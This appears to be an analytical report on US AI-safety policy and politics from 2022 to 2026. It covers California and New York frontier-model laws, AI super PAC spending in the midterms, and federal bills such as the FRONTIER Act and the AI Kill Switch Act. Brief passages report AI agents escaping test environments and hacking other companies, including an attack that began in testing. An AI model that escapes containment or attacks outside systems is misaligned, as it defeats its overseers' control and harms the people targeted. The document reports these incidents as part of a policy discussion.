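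The most prominent Democratic opponents were members of Congress from California. Nancy Pelosi, whose San Francisco seat Wiener has since won, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued that it addressed hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She, Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and five other House Democrats asked Newsom to veto it. Lofgren's argument resembled the left's complaint about effective altruism, but here it helped the technology companies, which also wanted the bill to fail.

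Wiener made large concessions that August. He dropped the bill's proposed state agency for frontier models and its criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety. He also cut most of the attorney general's proposed power to sue a careless company before its model had hurt anyone. Anthropic had asked for many of these changes, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill.

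The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He said that it singled out the biggest models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for anything risky. That explanation looks incomplete, because a year later he signed a bill with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Model size therefore can't have been the decisive problem, and he probably minded SB 1047's legal duties more. California also had economic reasons for caution, since it is home to most of the leading AI companies and depends heavily on income tax from their employees and investors.

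### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, and Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow much of that advice. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill with the Secure AI Project, another AI-safety group. In September, days before the final votes, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. Prominent Democrats resisted it much less than they had resisted SB 1047, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

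New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill that June. The RAISE Act, which Bores wrote with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, banned companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Encode campaigned for it. Hochul first proposed replacing most of the text with California's, and in December 2025 she agreed to sign a compromise. She got the ban removed and the maximum fines cut from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Bores and Gounardes kept a short deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

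| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (law, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

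Both governors accepted disclosure requirements and rejected the provisions that could have stopped a model's release. Companies had opposed even disclosure, and officials should learn from the reports about failures they would otherwise discover late or never. But a company that publishes a poor safety plan and follows it has mostly obeyed the law. A fine of $1 million is also trivial for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose annual revenues are in the tens of billions of dollars.

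These laws probably owe more to the alliance behind them than to either camp alone. The AI-safety groups supplied much of the technical detail, while Economic Security California Action and the unions could vouch for the bills to Democrats who had no interest in longtermism. SB 53's whistleblower protection suited both camps, because it helps engineers who fear a catastrophe and the labour movement has wanted such protection for workers in every industry.

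### What Democrats asked for after the September warnings

Democrats had begun pressing AI companies before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. They also called for hearings, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI agents*. But Republicans controlled the committees, so the signatories couldn't compel anyone to answer.

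Coxon's warning intensified the demands. Some members proposed a select committee on AI, and Bernie Sanders held briefings on its dangers. Amy Klobuchar kept negotiating with Senate Republicans over a bill that would make companies prove they were taking reasonable precautions. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Such a deal could have undone some of what Wiener and Bores had won.

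In October Lofgren and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices. They asked the companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* The requested deadline is shorter than New York's but is not binding.

The most detailed proposal came on October 7 from Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes her plan for NIST to write safety standards and for independent auditors to confirm that a powerful model meets them before its release. The plan is stricter than anything a Democratic governor has signed. Its standards would cover weapons, cyberattacks, agents that escape from testing, and loss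 of human control over AI.

Cantwell's plan also addresses the harms that the left accuses effective altruists of ignoring. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it would require human oversight when AI influences decisions about jobs, health care or credit, and would let people challenge those decisions. She also wants a hotline to Beijing for AI emergencies. If she can keep all of this in one bill, effective altruists and their critics on the left won't have to compete for Congress's attention.

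*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the role Cantwell's plan gives NIST because the agency's standards are usually voluntary. But Cantwell called for "enforceable" standards, which another agency would probably have to enforce. Cato also complained that she said nothing about conflicting state laws. Democrats who want to protect those laws may see that omission as an advantage.

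### Plans for January 2027

Lofgren is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee. After the election she promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). She opposed SB 1047, so the AI-safety community can't count on her to support strict duties on developers, but her October letter suggests that recent incidents have moved her towards more oversight.

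Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which she led from 2021 to 2025, and could turn her framework into a bill. In the House, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans legislation requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. She has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. The bill would leave state laws in place. It would cover a chatbot that defrauds a pensioner as well as an agent that attacks a power station, so Congress wouldn't have to decide which risks matter most.

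Hearings and investigations will be easier than laws, because they need no Republican votes. Casar has said AI executives should testify under oath, but leading Democrats have so far said more about Nvidia and Google. Hendrix and Jackson quote Jeffries promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Jim Himes of the House Intelligence Committee wants to know how Nvidia's most advanced chips reached China. On November 30, Casar and 36 other House Democrats asked the government to investigate Google over a plan to cut off its search engine in schools that disable AI for students.

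The AI-safety community would welcome tighter control of chips, and many of its members would probably support the schools. But neither inquiry would show whether a company can control its newest model, and the committees have limited staff and time.

Democrats also disagree about what to pass. National Law Review describes proposals ranging from NIST standards to a federal charter for AI companies like the ones banks hold, and says the party's tax writers want to raise taxes on AI and data centres. It also says a comprehensive law is unlikely to pass without a major incident. But on the morning after the election, Hashim predicted in Transformer that within months Congress would pass tough standards with mandatory testing and approval. He assumed that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. With 54 seats they would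 need six, and Trump could still veto the bill.

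## What has election money bought, from 2022 to 2026?

Donors close to effective altruism and the AI-safety community have spent more than $10 million on each of two candidates for Congress, Carrick Flynn in Oregon in 2022 and Alex Bores in New York in 2026. Both lost their primaries. The donors also backed candidates who won, including Scott Wiener in San Francisco, but some of those candidates would probably have won anyway.

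### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Flynn was effective altruism's first candidate for political office, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*. He had grown up in Oregon and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before seeking the Democratic nomination for a new congressional district south-west of Portland. His platform emphasised economic growth and preparing for pandemics, while the leading candidate promised better worker protections and stronger gun laws. Protect Our Future, a super PAC set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent about $11 million supporting Flynn.

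The money made Flynn well known in the district, but it also made people suspicious. Few locals had met Flynn outside his television ads, and he had voted in only two of the past 30 elections. One resident called him "Mr. Creepy Funds" and another thought he was a Russian bot. Some suspected that the cryptocurrency industry was using him. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, then spent nearly $1 million on Flynn in the same spring that Bankman-Fried gave it $6 million, and Flynn's rivals protested together.

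Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won the primary with about 37% of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18%, or roughly 13,000 votes. Bankman-Fried's committee had spent more than $800 for each vote Flynn received.

Flynn still finished second in a field of nine, a good result for someone almost nobody had heard of a few months earlier. The ads probably won him votes, but they couldn't give him a political record or local allies. That year Protect Our Future also spent about $1 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina state senator who had both, and she won her primary and the seat. She might have won without the help, but she was a much better bet than Flynn and cost a tenth as much to support.

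### Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried publicly gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections, nearly all to Democrats and allied groups. After his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, he claimed to have given Republicans about as much in secret.

Criminal cases later supported part of that claim. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, had given more than $20 million to Republicans in the same cycle. He pleaded guilty in 2023 to a scheme in which money from Bankman-Fried's companies paid for donations in his name. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, admitted to a similar role in donations to Democrats. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations. The cases show that his companies' money reached Republicans under someone else's name, but they don't prove that he gave the two parties equal amounts.

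FTX's collapse embarrassed Democrats first, because they had received most of the publicly disclosed donations. Many gave away sums equal to what they had received, and FTX's new managers asked politicians in both parties to return donations. The collapse also hurt effective altruism's reputation, and the movement's left-wing critics cited Sam Bankman-Fried as evidence against it.

His secret donations earned the movement no lasting goodwill among Republicans, who knew him as a Democratic donor. The adviser's memo that circulated in Trump's White House in September 2026 still used his name against effective altruism. Nobody measured what members of Congress thought of the movement before and after the fraud, so any estimate of the damage is a guess. Protect Our Future also lost its funder, and the AI-safety community had no super PAC of similar size until Public First appeared three years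 later.

### The two networks of 2026

Two rival networks dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. A few months after Leading the Future launched, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose it.

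Each network has one super PAC for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, so the same donors can appeal to each party's voters in different terms. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quoted an ad repeating Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported. An ad for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, praised her for standing up to drug companies. The quoted lines weren't about AI. Ads like these may elect a friendly candidate without showing what voters think about regulation.

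| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Best-known funders | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Total spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

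The spending totals and results in the table come from NDTV Profit, and the $63 million is Public First's own figure. A tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger totals probably include advertising that didn't ask anyone to vote for a candidate, and spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

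Public First's money is harder to trace than its rival's because Public First Action, the nonprofit in its network, doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic's $40 million was half of what it had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The public doesn't know who gave much of the rest.

Anthropic did not allow the nonprofit Public First Action to spend the company's gifts on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition makes less difference than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for staff and lobbying, the nonprofit can save more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

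### Alex Bores in New York

Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* noted that Bores announced his campaign for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, in the same week of October 2025 that Wiener entered his race. Leading the Future chose Bores, the main author of the RAISE Act, as its first target. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive group, told The New Republic that the plan copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had tried to "scare people into line" by spending heavily and early.

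The campaign against Bores began in December 2025. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, described it as part of a seven-figure effort that also supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. The ad for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI. The early message against Bores was about his AI legislation, but later ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for federal immigration authorities. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future. The network evidently chose this argument for its effect on Manhattan Democrats, regardless of its donors' views of the company.

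Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counted a slightly lower total of $21.3 million in federal filings, which was 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. Transformer reported that his opponents used this support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires.

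Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. He blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, and Leading the Future could claim that it had beaten a legislator who had written a major AI law. But Bores had almost twice as much outside money behind him as against him, so the attack ads can't fully explain his defeat. They may have helped him at first. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for the RAISE Act, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin is an ally of Bores, and a candidate can rise from single digits for many reasons, but $8 million of attacks would certainly have made Bores better known to voters.

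Leading the Future had kept one advocate of AI regulation out of Congress, but the result did little for its policy goals. Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

The network also lost donors because of the race. Brockman had planned to give it another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

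### Were Bores and Flynn the same mistake?

Flynn and Bores both had far more outside support in their Democratic primaries than newcomers to national politics normally get, and both came second to a state legislator. In each race, opponents could use the money as an argument against the candidate.

Flynn had almost no political record, while Bores had won elections in Manhattan and passed a law that voters could judge. Most of Flynn's support came from one man with a business to protect. Bores had many donors, including people who worked on AI safety, though several had a financial stake in Anthropic. The campaign against Bores would have forced almost any candidate to raise more money, and Flynn faced nothing like it.

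Flynn's defeat is good evidence that money can't replace local ties. Bores's defeat is harder to interpret, because a capable candidate can lose a crowded primary to another capable candidate. But Public First spent $15 million on his race, almost a quarter of what it says it spent on the midterms. Even if the money added several points to his vote, it didn't win him the seat, and because Lasher also supported regulation, Public First had less at stake than its spending suggested.

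### Scott Wiener and a Republican primary in Montana

Wiener's campaign started with more advantages. San Francisco voters had been electing him since 2010, first to the board of supervisors and then to the state senate, and many knew him for his work on housing. He was also seeking an open seat in one of the country's most Democratic cities. In mid-October Public First gave another $3 million to a separate super PAC that supported him, and he won in November.

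Leading the Future had largely left Wiener alone. In September, The New Republic listed 14 candidates whom Think Big had supported in Democratic primaries and only one it had opposed, Bores. Wiener's victory shows that the main author of California's AI laws could win in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. It's much weaker evidence that the $3 million made a difference, since he was a strong candidate without it.

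In Montana, the outside money came from Leading the Future, whose affiliate American Mission spent $877,000 on ads for Aaron Flint in a Republican primary. Flint beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. "I got crushed," Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times, adding that a grassroots candidate couldn't compete with that kind of money. The spending was large for a primary in a small state and may have widened Flint's lead, but it is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap on its own.

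Flint then lost the general election, even though American Mission spent another $590,428 on him. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent money against him. It also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### The November results

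The two large networks mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, Sledge found. Leading the Future spent about $10 million after the primaries, mostly on safe seats.

Its main exception was South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future, a linked super PAC that supports data centres, spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Lori Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom American Mission supported, also lost.

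Republicans backed by Public First also did badly. According to Stan, most Republicans whom either side of the AI fight had supported in the closest races lost. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* described the election as the Democrats' largest congressional landslide in half a century. A candidate's party mattered much more than which AI network had paid for their ads.

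Tomorrow Together had the best record, as its side won all six races it spent money on. The Democratic organisation, founded by the party strategists Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, supports limits on AI and data centres. Riccardi reported that it spent $6.5 million on the midterms. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported that $2.5 million of this went on ads against the Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. The other $4 million went to four swing House races. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported that the ads in those races would test voters' anxiety about AI.

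### Why win rates don't measure influence

A committee can improve its record by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, claimed 86 wins in 93 races. By the count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had supported candidates who lost.

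The same problem affects the comparison between the two AI networks. Leading the Future won about 85% of its races and Public First about 59%, but Leading the Future supported many incumbents in safe seats. It spent roughly $1.1 million per candidate, while Public First spent about $3.7 million. Public First seems to have made fewer and larger bets, which would lower its win rate even if each dollar did more good.

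A small donation to a candidate who was certain to win can't have changed the result, but it may get a lobbyist a meeting, and other politicians may notice that the donor rewards its friends.

Tomorrow Together's record deserves a little more credit, because it chose competitive House races and a Senate seat in Kansas, where Democrats had not won a Senate race for almost a century. Even so, six wins are easy to get in a landslide. If each of its six candidates already had an 85% chance of winning, all six would win about 38% of the time without any help (0.85⁶), and more often in practice, because a national swing moves every race in the same direction. Its first Senate ads also appeared less than two weeks before election day. White reported that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown from beating Husted in Ohio. The group's share of $2.5 million for two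 states was tiny by comparison.

To estimate the effect of the ads, researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without them, or survey voters before and after they ran, rather than just count victories.

### How much did voters care about AI?

Few voters chose a candidate mainly because of AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll before the election, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue (below 1% even in battleground states), while 22% named the economy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited these results and concluded that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI.

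The issue still mattered to campaigns. In almost half of the most important House races, the Democratic campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in the public notes it posts to guide outside groups. Technology ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising. One ad in Montana featured Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the government's testing office, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

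AI probably influenced many votes through other issues, such as electricity bills, jobs and corruption. That would fit the poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, in which most voters called AI and data centres a major factor. A voter can name several major factors but only one most important issue. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was the fourth or fifth largest cause of the backlash against Republicans. His estimate looks high next to the Siena poll.

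Local votes are clearer evidence, because people voted directly on data centres, and they rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. However, Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

### Did the winners do what their donors wanted?

Several politicians took Leading the Future's help and then supported rules that its donors dislike. Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI could "destroy our kids". Hashim and Irwin noted that the network spent $200,000 in October on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act.

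These cases suggest that voters' opinions limit what donors can buy. Alex Jacquez of the progressive Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters on this issue than of pro-AI spending. He wants that to be true, but the politicians above behaved as he predicted.

Leading the Future may not need much loyalty from the candidates it backs, though. A company that wants no new federal law can succeed if 41 senators block each bill, or if a few friendly members weaken it in committee. Supporters of regulation have to win in both chambers and then avoid or override a veto. Money spent on access can therefore be worth more to the side that opposes new law, even when most of its candidates promise voters some regulation.

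Public First's clearest return so far is a small group of members who understand AI policy and already wanted to regulate it. Its winners include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws, and Foushee, whom Bankman-Fried's committee had helped in 2022. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Foushee's primary in March 2026, when she narrowly beat Nida Allam, a progressive. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and has since promised to demand transparency and technical standards for generative AI. The money may well have decided such a close race. But Allam came from the part of the party that is most suspicious of AI companies, and Miller and colleagues don't suggest that she would have opposed AI rules.

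### The wealth still to come

Far more money could enter politics before the 2028 elections. Anthropic's founders have pledged $112 billion. If they and the company's employees spent a sum equal to 0.1% of that on politics, it would come to $112 million, almost as much as both AI networks together say they spent on the midterms.

Leicht warned in mid-2026 that this wealth could damage AI safety if it flowed through a few visible groups, because opponents would organise against it and politicians would start to see the whole subject as a fight between rich donors. He said heavy spending by industry had already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

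Leicht's main example was a draft bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the strongest state rules for frontier models into federal law and given CAISI more money, but also overridden many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran ads against Trahan, one of which ended with a vigil for dead children. Leicht thought politicians would learn from such attacks that proposing a compromise on AI safety was dangerous. He proposed that donors fund a wider range of organisations and super PACs, so that a politician who disagreed with the existing groups could still find support.

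The Bores race supports Leicht's argument about visible money, since opponents attacked Bores for his wealthy backers. But Leading the Future suffered the largest backlash of the cycle. It lost donors and became associated with an unpopular cause. Public First spent more and ended the year in a better position, partly because most voters agreed with it about regulation. Donors probably face less hostility when they want what the public wants, but that could change if Republicans persuade voters that Anthropic is buying rules for itself.

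Leicht's argument about Trahan is less convincing. Her plans for the new Congress, including the CLAIM Act, show that the ads didn't drive her away from AI safety, though they may have made her more careful about overriding the states. He admits that he liked the original draft, so he had a reason to see its opponents as reckless. Still, he is right that a less committed member of Congress might have dropped the subject.

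More organisations would give politicians more choice, but if they all depended on Anthropic's shareholders, their opponents would still see them as one group. Public First Action could do more to ease that suspicion by naming its donors.

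## Does work with both parties in Congress last longer than work through the White House?

Laws tend to outlast executive orders because a president can't repeal a law without Congress. But by early December 2026, AI-safety advocates had not got a law on frontier models through Congress. Their biggest success with both parties came in 2025, when they helped stop a ban on state AI laws.

### The argument against relying on one party's president

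Jason Green-Lowe argued for working with both parties in 2025, when he ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for strong AI-safety laws. In the discussion of his post *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, he complained that advocates had ignored his advice to "insist that the bills you endorse have co-sponsors from both parties". Executive orders have no co-sponsors, but Green-Lowe thought it careless to push for one that only Democrats supported, and said advocates should first have found Republicans willing to endorse the policy in public.

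Green-Lowe also thought Biden's 2023 order offered too little to justify the risk, because a company could report that a model looked dangerous and then release it anyway. Preventing such releases would have taken further laws, and he argued that going around Congress made those laws harder to pass.

But his own account suggests the damage was limited. The Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting to see what position Trump would take. He attributed Republican opposition to a wish to reject everything Biden had done and a general dislike of regulation, which would have existed without the order.

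One reader replied that advocates had gone to the White House because they expected little from Congress and thought time might be short. The reader also defended the order, arguing that it drew attention to safety tests and that a company has more reason to fix a problem if it must report it. Green-Lowe didn't expect Congress to act soon either. His group planned to write bills and brief members before a crisis, so that Congress would have something ready to pass when it wanted to act.

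### How the ban on state AI laws failed

The 2025 vote is the best evidence for Green-Lowe's approach. Ted Cruz, who led the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested the ban at a hearing in May, and some prominent technology executives welcomed it, the Daily Herald reported. AI-safety advocates called it a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the safety group led by Brad Carson of Public First, helped organise a letter from 260 state lawmakers, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. The signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent.

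Cruz tried to save the ban by offering a compromise to Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety online. The compromise would have shortened the ban from ten years to five, required states to accept it if they wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, and exempted some child-protection laws. But critics said it would still have stopped states from enforcing AI rules that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

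Blackburn pulled out of the deal after child-safety advocates, Republican governors and many House Republicans protested, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban entirely. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

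The senators were less united than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after his compromise collapsed, and Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote to keep it. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, a shorter ban might well have passed. The people who changed her mind talked mostly about children and consumers rather than catastrophe, so safety groups probably couldn't have won without them.

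The vote left Republicans free to support overriding state laws later. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn defended the states' right to act until Congress passes its own laws on children's safety, creators' rights and privacy. She was willing to let a federal law override state laws if she approved of it.

### The White House push for preemption

After Congress refused, the administration went after state AI laws by other means. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's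 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces these steps.

None of them is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC has authority to override state AI laws. It has a good case, because preemption normally depends on a law Congress has passed.

But even without that authority, a White House can put pressure on states. In a February 2026 letter, it told the Republican leader of Utah's senate that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, was "unfixable". The bill would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A committee of Utah's lower house had approved it without dissent, but it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican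 primary in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Colorado also retreated in May, when it replaced its AI law with one that the Electronic Privacy Information Center considers weaker. At the time, xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original law, but no court had ruled. The state may have had other reasons for the change, since business groups had long disliked the original.

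### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft law that offered the industry preemption of state laws in return for federal safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two more members from each party joined them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Trahan and Obernolte making the same point as Green-Lowe, that AI policy "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties".

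For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. In return, developers of frontier models would have had to disclose more about them, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and accept outside checks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The legislation would also give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That annual sum is ten times the office's 2026 budget. A president would also find it harder to close an office that Congress had created.

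The draft had sponsors from both parties but still met opposition from both sides. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil-society and labour groups opposed it. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Another letter from state lawmakers, with 203 signatures, opposed the three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia, one of the signatories, later said, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

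Leading safety groups also rejected the draft, although it contained much of what they wanted. According to Leicht, they expected growing public concern to bring a better offer later, and they had tied themselves to the alliance that defeated the 2025 ban. That alliance had been easy to hold together when its members only had to agree on what to stop, but it included labour unions, child-safety groups and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

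The draft was split up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The main safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan as a co-sponsor. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or release if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, as signed, gives officials that much power.

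The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, after Democrats had won Congress, Trahan published an outline of a different version, which would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline.

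The safety groups' decision to wait therefore looks right so far. But according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Industry has little reason to support a floor, because companies would still face different rules in different states. If Obernolte leaves, advocates will have to choose between backing a bill they like better and following Green-Lowe's rule of endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties.

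### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

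The sponsors acted two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but their bill might not have covered the attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, where the attack began, and the model involved was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this gap, which the sponsors could fix by changing a few words.

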